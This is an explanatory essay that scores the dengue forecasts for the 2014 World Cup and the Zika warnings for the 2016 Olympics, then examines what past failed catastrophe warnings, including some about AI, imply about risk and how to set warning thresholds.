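The warning level matched the outcome in seven of the 12 areas, but the levels leave out much of the forecasts' detail. Recife counts as a false alarm because its 19% forecast chance of high dengue was one point above the trigger, yet the model's average forecast was a rate of 142, close to the actual 161. Recife and Natal had the same warning level, although the model gave Natal two and a half times the chance of high dengue.

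The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For the event "high dengue", Natal contributes (0.48 − 1)², or 0.270, Fortaleza (0.46 − 1)², or 0.292, and Recife (0.19 − 0)², or 0.036. Brasília, where high dengue happened despite a stated probability of 7%, contributes (0.07 − 1)², or 0.865. The other eight areas add 0.077 between them. The total is 1.540, and dividing by the 12 areas gives a Brier score of about 0.128.

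For comparison, about 16% of the microregions had high dengue in the Junes of 2000 to 2013. A forecaster who knew only this and gave every host city a 16% chance of high dengue would have scored (3 × 0.84² + 9 × 0.16²) / 12, or about 0.196. The actual forecast scored about a third better.

The forecast's lead depends on Fortaleza and Natal. If dengue had stayed below the high threshold in both, the forecast would have scored 0.118, worse than the 0.082 for a constant 16%. The two cities are in neighbouring states with similar weather, so they can hardly be counted as two independent successes. They were also easy to pick, since according to Lowe and colleagues, every group that published a dengue forecast for the World Cup expected a higher risk there.

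### Brasília and São Paulo

Brasília accounts for more than half of the total error, but that doesn't show that 7% was the wrong probability. Nine of the 12 areas had no warning of high dengue. If their stated probabilities were right and the areas were independent, there was a 51% chance that at least one of the nine would have high dengue, as Brasília did.

The forecast probabilities of high dengue for the 12 areas add up to an expected total of 1.8 areas, and three areas had high dengue. Under the same assumptions, three or more would have it about a quarter of the time. The result is compatible with both good calibration and probabilities that were much too low, because 12 areas in one month are too few to distinguish between them.

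The forecast looks worse at the lower threshold. Its probabilities of medium or high dengue add up to 3.9 expected areas, but nine areas had it. If the areas were independent, the chance of nine or more would have been below one in 2,000. They weren't independent, because a bad season affects many places at once, and June 2014 was bad, with high dengue in about 25% of the microregions instead of the usual 16%. Even so, the forecast probably understated the risk in the host cities. The clearest failure was São Paulo, where the model gave low risk a 99% probability and the rate was medium. The Brier score for high dengue still counts São Paulo as a perfect forecast, because the model gave high dengue a probability of 0% there and it did not happen.

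Lowe and colleagues offer explanations for both cities. In São Paulo, a severe drought probably led people to store water in containers, where mosquitoes breed. In Brasília, a different type of the virus may have become dominant, leaving more people without immunity. They also suspect that data from February were too old to show what was coming. Supporting this, another group that used dengue reports up to May did predict a raised risk in Brasília, so the 7% may have been reasonable in March but out of date by June.

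### The rest of Brazil

The 553 microregions provide a much larger test. Lowe and colleagues compared their model's high warnings with those of a simpler model, which predicted high dengue wherever the average June rate for 2000–2013 was above 300.

| | Forecast | Seasonal average |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 81 | 46 |
| False alarms | 94 | 55 |
| Misses | 60 | 95 |
| Correct rejections | 318 | 357 |
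| Hit rate | 57% | 33% |
| False alarm ratio | 54% | 54% |
| False alarm rate | 23% | 13% |

More than half of the warnings were false alarms under either method. The forecast issued 74 more warnings than the seasonal average did, catching 35 more outbreaks and adding 39 false alarms. An agency that warns more often usually has to include places where an outbreak is less likely, so its false alarm ratio rises. The ratio did not rise here, which suggests that the climate and February's cases provided information that the seasonal average lacked.

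The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the researchers had tuned the 18% trigger to catch outbreaks, while the seasonal-average model warned only if a typical June was already above the threshold. A looser warning rule for the simple model would also have caught more outbreaks, but with an unknown number of extra false alarms. Some of the forecast's higher hit rate may therefore come from its looser rule. Still, when the researchers repeated the exercise for each June from 2000 to 2013, fitting the model without the year being tested, the forecast had the higher hit rate every time except in 2004, when Brazil had the least dengue.

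The forecast was right in 399 areas, so scoring by the share of correct calls would have ranked it below the seasonal average, which was right in 403, and a model that never issued a warning, which would have been right in 412.

### Estimates for visitors in 2014

Both sets of figures concern residents. A group led by Eduardo Massad of the University of São Paulo had estimated 33 dengue cases among foreign visitors to the World Cup, with a range of 3 to 59. *The risk of dengue for non-immune foreign visitors* (Ximenes, Amaku and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Brazilian authorities documented three cases, in one Japanese and two American citizens.

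Grubaugh and Andersen (2016), in *Navigating the Zika panic*, took this as a sign that such estimates are fairly accurate. That is generous, because three is at the very bottom of the range and the central estimate was 11 times too high. Ximenes and colleagues, who include Massad, attribute the low count to unusually little dengue in all the host cities that year. This fits Rio but not Brasília, where Lowe and colleagues call the June rate unprecedented. The count may also have been incomplete, since the Brazilian authorities might never have learned of visitors who fell ill after flying home. The same problem arose with Zika two years later.

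### The case for postponing or moving the Olympics

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan wrote the open letter to WHO with three others and published it on a bioethics website. By his account in *Rio Olympics Later*, they argued that the Brazilian strain of Zika caused microcephaly, in which babies are born with abnormally small heads, and probably Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. They also argued that some of the 500,000 expected foreign visitors might catch the virus and take it to poor countries in South Asia and Africa that had so far escaped it, and that nobody had to run this risk because the Games could take place later or elsewhere.

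The signatories knew that August is winter in Rio and that mosquitoes would be less active, but replied that travellers would be going home to the northern summer, when mosquitoes there peak. They added that dengue cases in Rio were 320% higher than in the same months of 2015 and 1,150% higher than in those of 2014, despite a campaign to kill mosquitoes.

Attaran (2016), another of the letter's authors, had made the case more strongly earlier in May, in *Off the Podium*. He thought that Zika would spread around the world anyway, but that the Games would speed it up and leave less time to develop a vaccine. He argued that a single infected traveller could be enough to start an epidemic, because genetic studies had traced Brazil's whole epidemic to one introduction of the virus.

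### The replies

Codeço and colleagues, who model epidemics in Rio, answered with local data. In cool weather the virus needs more than two weeks to develop inside a mosquito, and most mosquitoes die sooner. Dengue spreads steadily in Rio only when the daily minimum temperature is above 22°C, which normally happens from mid-November. Using dengue as a stand-in for Zika, they expected about four visitors to fall ill, with a range of 1 to 36. They also objected to the comparison years in the letter. An extreme drought had made 2014 the lowest dengue season on record, and 2015 had a third as many cases as the seasons of 2011 to 2013. Almost any year would have looked alarming by comparison.

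They argued that it was probably too late to prevent Zika's global spread. More than a million tourists had come to Rio for Carnival in February, when Zika was at its height there, and the virus was already spreading locally in 60 countries. They also argued that postponing the Games until nearer Rio's summer might make matters worse. These are good arguments against a delay of a few months, but weaker ones against moving the Games to a city without Zika.

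WHO (2016) similarly stated on 28 May that cancelling or moving the Games would "not significantly alter the international spread" of the virus. In June, its emergency committee rated the risk of further international spread from the Games as "very low", citing the winter and Brazil's mosquito control (WHO, 2016). Neither statement included a numerical estimate.

Other replies focused on the danger to visitors. Massad and two colleagues wrote to *The Lancet* that Zika was not a good enough reason for anyone who was not pregnant to stay away, according to Toledo, writing for the news agency of the São Paulo research funder FAPESP. That may have been sound advice for travellers, but the letter they were answering had already accepted that the risk to each person was low.

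### How many infections the models predicted

Grubaugh and Andersen treated the two risks separately and gave figures for visitors. Massad's group had estimated a visitor's chance of catching Zika at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 30,000, or 5 to 15 infections during the Games. Grubaugh and Andersen cited a second estimate of 3 to 80 infections and concluded that about 10 were likely.

The figure of 3 to 80 mixes two ranges. Undark (2016) reports that researchers at Yale University expected 6 to 80 visitors to catch the virus in Rio and 3 to 37 to still have it in their blood when they returned home. They assumed that visitors would be as exposed as residents, though they believed air-conditioned hotels would protect many of them, so the 80 was a worst case rather than a forecast. Much of the range's width probably comes from uncertainty about how many people in Rio were infected. In The Conversation,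 the researchers estimated that the state had between about 16,000 and 144,000 infections in 2015.

*Environmental and Social Change Drive the Explosive Emergence of Zika Virus*, a 2017 review by Ali, Gugliemini and colleagues, cites a still lower risk from mosquito bites of 1.8 in a million, which would mean about one infection among half a million visitors.

### What the tests found

WHO announced on 2 September, 12 days after the closing ceremony and before the Paralympics began, that it knew of no confirmed Zika case. Medical Xpress' *No Zika cases detected among Olympics participants* (2016) reports that the evidence included Brazilian data on athletes and spectators who had sought medical attention during the Games. People who felt well would not be in those data. Henry's news item *WHO*, in *The Scientist*, noted at the time that WHO acknowledged some cases might have gone undetected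 and a few might still appear.

Two groups of researchers looked for infections in people whether or not they had felt ill. Rodriguez-Valero, Borobia and colleagues (2017), in *Zika Virus Screening among Spanish Team Members*, tested the blood of 117 athletes and other participants after their return. Nearly half remembered at least one mosquito bite, but none turned out to have had Zika. Four had antibodies that reacted in an initial test, but a more specific test was negative, and all four had been vaccinated against yellow fever, which a related virus causes.

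University of Utah Health's *U.S. Olympians at the 2016 Rio Games Were Infected With West Nile* (2017) describes the larger American study, in which researchers tested the blood of 457 athletes and staff. None had caught Zika, but 27 had caught West Nile virus, three chikungunya and two dengue. The researchers had also taken blood from the same people before departure, so they could tell that these infections were new.

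The researchers attributed the infections to Brazil. According to The Hospitalist, they ruled out Houston, where the team had gathered for a few days before flying out. But they collected the second samples up to 12 weeks after the athletes returned, and West Nile virus circulates in much of the United States in late summer, so some of the 27 people infected with it may have caught it at home.

Together, the two studies found no Zika in 574 people, too few to detect a risk as small as the models predicted. Team members were also unlike most spectators. In the Spanish group, 95% had used mosquito repellent and almost all had received advice about Zika before leaving.

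### What zero reports mean

The more infections doctors would be expected to notice, the more surprising it is when no cases are reported. If infections occur independently and each one is unlikely, the number that doctors notice follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *m*, the chance of noticing none is *e*^−*m*.

If 10 infections are expected and all of them are noticed, *m* is 10, and the chance of zero reports is about 1 in 22,000. But more than 80% of Zika infections cause no symptoms, according to Ali and colleagues. If only one infection in five is noticed, *m* falls to 2, and the chance of zero reports rises to about 14%. The share noticed may be even lower, because symptoms are usually mild and some people who have them never see a doctor.

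| Infections expected | Chance of zero reports if doctors notice all | If they notice one in five | If they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 37% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 14% | 37% |
| 15 | Under 0.001% | 5% | 22% |
| 80 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.03% |

The American study suggests that the last two columns, in which doctors notice only some of the infections, are more realistic. Only 12 of the 32 people with new infections answered a survey about their health, and three of them reported symptoms, which soon passed. The study covered other viruses, but most of the infections would probably have gone undetected if nobody had tested the whole group.

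Zero reports are therefore compatible with Massad's range, particularly its lower half, and with about one infection, but not with 80. According to MDedge, the Yale researchers had expected 16 people to have symptoms if 80 were infected, and it's hard to believe that doctors on the alert for Zika would have missed all 16. This counts against the worst-case assumptions about exposure and about Zika in Rio, which the researchers themselves considered pessimistic. The epidemic had been shrinking since about March, although this was not clear when the researchers planned their study.

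### Why the count does not score the letter

The signatories compared the Games as scheduled with later or relocated ones and did not predict how many visitors would be infected. Scoring their claim would require knowing how Zika would have spread without the Games in Rio, which nobody can observe.

It would still be relevant if no visitors had been infected, because they could not have taken the virus home. The absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence, because infected travellers without symptoms can pass Zika on. A handful of unnoticed infections would have been enough to create the danger the letter described.

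How great that danger was depends on how often one infected traveller starts an outbreak. Grubaugh and Andersen drew the opposite conclusion from Attaran's genetic evidence. They reasoned that if outbreaks began easily, travellers would have started several in Brazil, and the studies would have found several introductions instead of one. This is plausible and fits the mathematics of chains of infection that die out, but it is less convincing because no one knows how many infected travellers arrived in Brazil without starting an outbreak.

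They also compared the Games with ordinary travel. By one estimate, 100 to 400 people with Zika would enter Europe in 2016 even without the Games, so another 10 worldwide would make little difference. If that is right, the Games could have added to the risk, as the letter's signatories held, without significantly changing the spread, as WHO held.

Attaran had gone further, writing of "when (not if)" the Games would speed up the spread. Tracing an outbreak in a previously Zika-free country to someone returning from Rio would support his claim. WHO mentioned no such outbreak in September. It noted that Zika was still reaching new areas, but the virus had been doing that before the Games. Twelve days after the closing ceremony was also too early to tell whether a returning visitor had started a new outbreak.

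## What a run of non-events shows about risk

The Zika letter was one warning about one event. Sceptics more often point to a whole series of catastrophes that people feared and that never came. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past warnings of catastrophe failed.
2. The new warning is of the same kind.
3. So the new warning will probably fail too.

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) uses this argument against an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bailey's examples include the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 feared that nuclear war would end the human race before 2000 and put the odds at "about three to one against survival". Later in the 1960s, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival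 of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) adds the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that he did not believe anything could prevent a nuclear world war.

Opponents of the AI industry argue the same way. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that developers have raised alarms for years to advertise the power of their products, and that none of the dangers has occurred.

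*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that defends concern about AI, calls the argument from failed warnings valid but weak. The record of failed warnings is still a reasonable place to start, because it is a kind of base rate, and anyone who ignores it will tend to overestimate the next danger. How much we can infer from it depends on how rare the feared events were, what the forecasters had claimed, and who compiled the list.

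### Most warnings of rare events are false alarms

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
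| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts still clearly contained information, because a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and less than 1% of his other forecasts. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. This gives Finley 55% minus 2.6%, or about 0.52, while someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero. Gilbert's measure removes the hits a forecaster would get by luck. Finley could have expected about two hits if he had placed his 100 tornado forecasts at random, and he scored 0.22 after this correction. Both scores show some skill, but they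 differ too much for either to settle how much skill he had.

Some of the 72 apparent false alarms may have been correct. Finley warned that his network of more than 800 reporting stations was too sparse to cover the districts, so some tornadoes may have gone unreported.

Much better forecasters than Finley would also produce mostly false alarms if the event were rare enough. Suppose a hazard strikes in 1 case in 1,000, and an agency has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 events, and the agency will have warned of 90 of them. It will also have issued warnings in 5% of the 99,900 uneventful cases, which is 4,995. Only 90 of its 5,085 warnings, or 1.8%, will have been followed by the event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result directly:

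P(event | warning) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018.

A sceptic who dismisses each of this agency's warnings as a false alarm will therefore be right about 98% of the time. Yet each warning raises the probability of the event almost 18-fold, from 0.1% to 1.8%. When the agency stays silent, the probability falls to about 1 in 9,500. For half of its warnings to come true, the agency would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, which hardly any forecaster could manage.

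For rare events, the sceptic's conclusion is usually correct about good forecasters as well as bad ones. People shouldn't necessarily ignore the warning, though, because a danger can be worth acting on at a probability of 1.8%.

### What a count of zero can rule out

Some of the feared events have never happened. Surgeons have a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula that the statistician James Hanley helped to popularise in 1983. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

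If the event has probability *p* in each case, the chance of *n* cases without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher value of *p*, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

For the 117 members of the Spanish Olympic team who tested negative for Zika, the upper limit on the risk is 3/117, or about 2.6%. Model estimates of a visitor's risk were about 1 in 30,000 or less. Rodriguez-Valero and colleagues wrote that the lack of cases "supports" those estimates, but the support is very slight. The chance that all 117 tests would be negative was 99.6% if the risk was 1 in 30,000, and still 89% if it was 1 in 1,000. Bringing the upper limit down to 1 in 30,000 would have taken about 90,000 negative tests.

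The rule of three gives a limit, but people often want a best estimate. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives one. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the estimated probability that it will happen in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the Spanish team this gives 1/119, or 0.8%, about 250 times the models' figure of 1 in 30,000.

The gap comes from the starting assumption in Laplace's rule. The rule treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before there are any data, which makes its initial estimate 50%. No one who knew anything about Zika in the Brazilian winter would have started at 50%. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives an estimate of about 0.4% for the same 117 tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends using what is already known about the danger, partly because supposedly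 neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions, and concludes that it is better to be "candid than conservative".

The upper limit given by the rule of three is deliberately cautious, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the caution compounds when analysts combine several limits. Suppose each of ten unrelated complications has not occurred in 300 operations. The limit for each is 1%, so the limits add up to 10%, but it is very unlikely that all ten risks are at their limits.

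The same arithmetic applies, roughly, to nuclear war, which has not happened in the 81 years since 1945. If each year carried the same independent risk, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.7% a year, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1.2%. Russell's odds of three to one against survival, spread evenly over the 37 years from 1963 to 2000, also come to 3.7% a year. The 81 years without nuclear war are therefore only just enough to exclude Russell's figure at the usual 95% standard. They are far too few to show that the risk is small, since even with a constant risk of 1% a year, there would be a 44% chance of no nuclear war in 81 years.

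### Judging the forecaster

A run of non-events can also be used to judge the people who gave the warnings. Suppose a forecaster has warned of ten independent dangers, giving each the same probability, and none has occurred. How surprising that is depends on the number the forecaster gave:

| Probability given to each danger | Chance that all ten fail to occur | Non-events in a row before the chance drops below 5% |
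|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 25% | 6% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 75% | 0.0001% | 3 |

If ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that none happens is about one in a thousand. A run of non-events therefore quickly discredits confident warnings but is only weak evidence against modest ones.

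A more sceptical forecaster who had given each of the ten dangers a probability of 0.5% would have had a 95% chance of seeing none of them. The record therefore favours the sceptic over the forecaster who said 5% by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1, and over the one who said 50% by almost 1,000 to 1.

The same test applies to Russell, though on a single outcome. Humanity had a 25% chance of reaching 2000 if he was right and a 95% chance if the true risk was 5%, so its survival favours the lower figure by nearly four to one. Bailey can fairly count this against Russell. Ehrlich gave no probability but said that what he predicted would happen, and it didn't. Morgenthau sounded just as certain but gave no date, so no number of peaceful years can strictly refute him, although each one makes his claim harder to believe.

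Mueller points out that recent warnings about AI are harder to prove wrong. If people give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and humanity survives, he writes, they can announce that they were "90 percent right". He has a point, because one decade without catastrophe would barely test their forecast. It would favour a forecast of 0.1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1. But the same problem applies to every forecast of a small probability, including the sceptic's. People who said 10% would deserve no credit for the outcome either, and would have to be judged mainly on their other forecasts.

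Those other forecasts must concern separate dangers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a technology has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, will cause a disaster within ten years. If the forecaster repeats the warning every year, it is still one prediction, with a 95% chance that the ten years pass without a disaster. A critic may mistakenly count ten failed warnings and use the table's figure of 60% instead.

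The table cannot be applied to the many public warnings that include no probability. A speaker who sounded certain can claim afterwards to have meant 5%, and a critic can interpret a warning about a small risk as a claim of certainty.

### Who chose the cases

On 2 February 2020, the *Observer* published a column on the new coronavirus in Wuhan under a headline about "why we always overplay the threat of the new". The column, which Malik (2020) republished as *Pandemics Threaten More Than Our Health*, discussed how fear and stigma accompany epidemics. People had overplayed the threat of many past epidemics, but this virus caused a pandemic within weeks.

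One counterexample does not refute a general tendency, but sceptics seldom know how general the tendency is. Scott Alexander makes this complaint on his blog Astral Codex Ten about people who cite old fears of coffee to show that AI is safe. Finding a failed warning after looking for one shows only that at least one exists, which readers already knew. An example drawn at random from all past warnings would tell them a little more. Alexander also lists dangers that people took too lightly until many had been hurt, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. To use either kind of case as a guide, one would have to show that it is more common than the other, and he doubts that anyone has done so.

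Lists of real disasters also mislead. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, tested the effect of examining forecasts only after an extreme event. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a skilled forecaster could foresee and a larger part that nobody could. The best possible forecaster predicted the foreseeable part. An "extremist" predicted the same number plus 2.5, which was almost always much too high.

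| Average squared error | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster's error was about ten times as large as the other's over all the outcomes, but smaller for the most extreme ones. Anyone who judged the two only after disasters would prefer the worse forecaster, and forecasters who knew this would have a reason to predict disaster every time.

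Judging experts by the outcome can have serious consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Few people would have looked into the experts' reassurances if there had been no earthquake.

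A list of failed warnings is biased because it includes only cases in which nothing happened, so a forecaster who never warns always scores best. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said, never by what happened afterwards. For warnings, that means counting how many of all the warnings an agency or person issued over some period came true, and how many events occurred without a warning. The dengue forecast for Brazil's 553 microregions allowed such a count, but lists of famous prophecies do not.

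### Which cases are comparable

Even a complete list of old warnings helps only if they resemble the new one. Bailey's examples include nuclear war, famine, the extinction of animal species and a peak in oil production. In each case somebody prominent predicted something terrible, but the causes have little in common and the forecasters used very different methods.

A narrower class can give a very different answer. If it contains only predictions of human extinction, every past prediction has failed. If it contains predictions of mass death, some came true, including those Alexander names about the Second World War and AIDS. For AI, Freitas-Groff (2023) found in *AI Reference Classes* that the choice and interpretation of the class could move the starting probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The sceptic therefore needs a separate argument for the second premise,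 that the new warning is of the same kind.

Sceptics of catastrophe warnings are often told that old frequencies no longer apply because conditions have changed. The economist Robin Hanson answers this in *This Time Is Always Different*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, and that most of them were unprecedented in some respect. If novelty were enough to set the record aside, we could never use the record. He asks for concrete reasons to expect a particular change to be unusually bad.

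It is fair to ask for a concrete reason to doubt that past experience is still a good guide to a risk, and sometimes people can give one. During the 2014 drought in São Paulo, for example, people stored water in containers. Anyone who saw this would have had such a reason to doubt that the previous 14 years were still a good guide to dengue there.

A growing risk can also leave a reassuring record. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year. There is a 97% chance that the first five years will pass without a disaster, and a 71% chance that one will occur in the next five. The rule of three and Laplace's rule both assume a constant risk, so neither would reveal the increase, but separately measuring what drives the risk might.

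Past frequencies can mislead even when the underlying risk stays the same, if a few rare events account for most of the harm. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Suppose a disease has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills 10. On average it kills about 1,010 people a year. But there is about a 60% chance that a 50-year record will include no catastrophic year, and anyone who averages the deaths in such a record will get 10 a year, about a hundredth of the long-run average.

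### Extinctions that nobody could have recorded

Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong. Survivors would see the same record however high the risk had been, because a correct prediction would leave nobody to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that, for this reason, Earth's long survival doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare. They instead used the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation to calculate an upper limit of one such event per billion years.

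In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extend the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other catastrophes that might have left no one to study them. They conclude that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low. In one of their examples, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such periods, about 50 would pass without a catastrophe, 5 would have one that humanity survived, and 45 would end in extinction. Survivors would see a catastrophe in only 5 of the 55 remaining periods, so they would estimate the risk at 1 in 11 when it was actually 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high.

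Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation does not count humanity's survival itself as evidence. Suppose survivors look back on 11 periods with one catastrophe and want to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Humanity would survive all 11 periods only 0.14% of the time if the chance is 1 in 2, but 39% of the time if it is 1 in 11, so survival favours 1 in 11 by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record with exactly one catastrophe is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. The combined evidence still favours 1 in 11, the frequency in the record, by about 72 to 1.

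The dispute is over whether people may treat their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's history and would have survived even if humanity had died out. The Martian could clearly take humanity's survival as a sign that the risk was low, and a human who knows the same facts has no good reason to conclude otherwise. This argument seems persuasive, though it depends on a contested view of what people can learn from their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably adequate, though it admits that many clever people disagree.

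If Thomas is right, the sceptic can count humanity's whole past as evidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 a year. But that record covers only dangers present throughout. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of those years, and advanced AI for far fewer.

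## When an improbable catastrophe justifies a warning

People can rarely rule out a catastrophe just because it has not happened so far, so they often have to decide what to do about a small probability. A sensible decision also depends on what protection costs and how much harm it would prevent. Meteorologists weigh these with a simple formula called the cost–loss rule.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose someone can either protect against an event or do nothing. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and it prevents the whole loss, *L*.

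| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | *C* | *C* |
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |

If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while protection always costs *C*. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth buying when the probability of the event is above 1%. Suppose an agency issues a warning whenever the probability is above that threshold, and the average probability behind its warnings is 2%. If its forecasts are well calibrated, the event will follow about two warnings in every 100, and the other 98 will be false alarms. People who heed all 100 warnings pay 100 for protection, while people who ignore them lose about 200. Every warning was worth heeding, because nobody could tell beforehand which two the event would follow.

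Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the shepherd boy, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and the loss would be $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his cries could then be false alarms, but in the fable the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

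The rule also shows which users a set of warnings can help. In the invented record of 100 football tournaments, the health agency issued 24 measles warnings and missed 4 of the 10 outbreaks. Under the standard formula set out by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, hosts who followed the warnings would pay 24*C* + 4*L* in total. Protecting every time would cost 100*C*, and never protecting would cost 10*L*. If protection costs 10% of the loss, following the warnings costs as much as 6.4 outbreaks, compared with 10 for either alternative. But protecting every time is cheapest if protection costs 1% of the loss, and never protecting is cheapest if it costs 30%. The warnings are useful only to hosts whose protection costs between about 5% and 25% of the loss.

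Protection seldom prevents the whole loss. If it prevents a fraction *r*, its expected benefit is *prL*, and the threshold probability becomes *C*/(*rL*). With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, protection is worthwhile above a probability of 2% if it prevents half the loss, and above 5% if it prevents a fifth. If it prevents less than 1% of the loss, it isn't worthwhile even when the event is certain.

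*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) cites an estimate that responding to a flood warning costs about 2% of the damage it can avoid, which puts the threshold for a warning at only 2%. Lowe and colleagues chose their 18% trigger for high dengue on statistical grounds, but by the same reasoning it would suit precautions that cost 18% of the harm they prevent.

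### Adding a price for lost trust

So far, a false alarm has cost only the protection that people took for nothing. If it also makes them less willing to respond next time, the agency should wait for a higher probability. Suppose each false alarm does damage worth *T* to the agency's credibility. Issuing a warning is then worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* + *T*)/(*L* + *T*).

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2% if *T* is 1, and to 10% if *T* is 10. Missing an event can also damage credibility, which lowers the threshold. If *T* is 10 and the damage to credibility from a miss is 50, the threshold is about 7%.

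Nobody knows how large *T* is. Roulston and Smith instead modelled how many people respond to warnings. In their simplest version, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the share of people who respond equals the agency's threshold for issuing a warning. Raising the threshold therefore leads more people to respond, but the agency misses more events. The table shows the results when protection costs almost nothing.

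| Threshold for a warning | People who respond | False alarm ratio | Share of losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| 58% | 58% | 21% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 17% |

The best threshold is about 58%, although the cost–loss rule alone would put it near zero. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the public's intolerance of false alarms might justify such a high figure. But their hypothetical public is extraordinarily intolerant. At a threshold of 1%, 99% of people ignore the warnings even though half of the warnings come true.

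In a more forgiving version, about 40% of people respond when the threshold is 1%, and 79% when it is 30%. If protection costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%.

Those gains require forecasts that often reach high probabilities. Where confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that adjusting the threshold saves less than 5%. Catastrophe forecasts are closer to this case. If the forecast probability of a disaster never exceeds 5%, an agency with a 30% threshold will never warn of it. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability itself, so that forecasters need not guess their users' costs or tolerance. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, describes how this could go wrong. The boy announces a 5%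 chance, no wolf comes, and the villagers conclude that his probabilities were wrong.

Sawada and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose preparedness depends equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in the warnings. Trust ranges from 0 to 1. In the basic version of the model, it rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. In one run, a series of false alarms in the 430s reduced trust so much that a severe flood in year 452 did extra damage, even though the warning was correct. False alarms therefore had what the researchers call an "implicit cost" even when protection was free.

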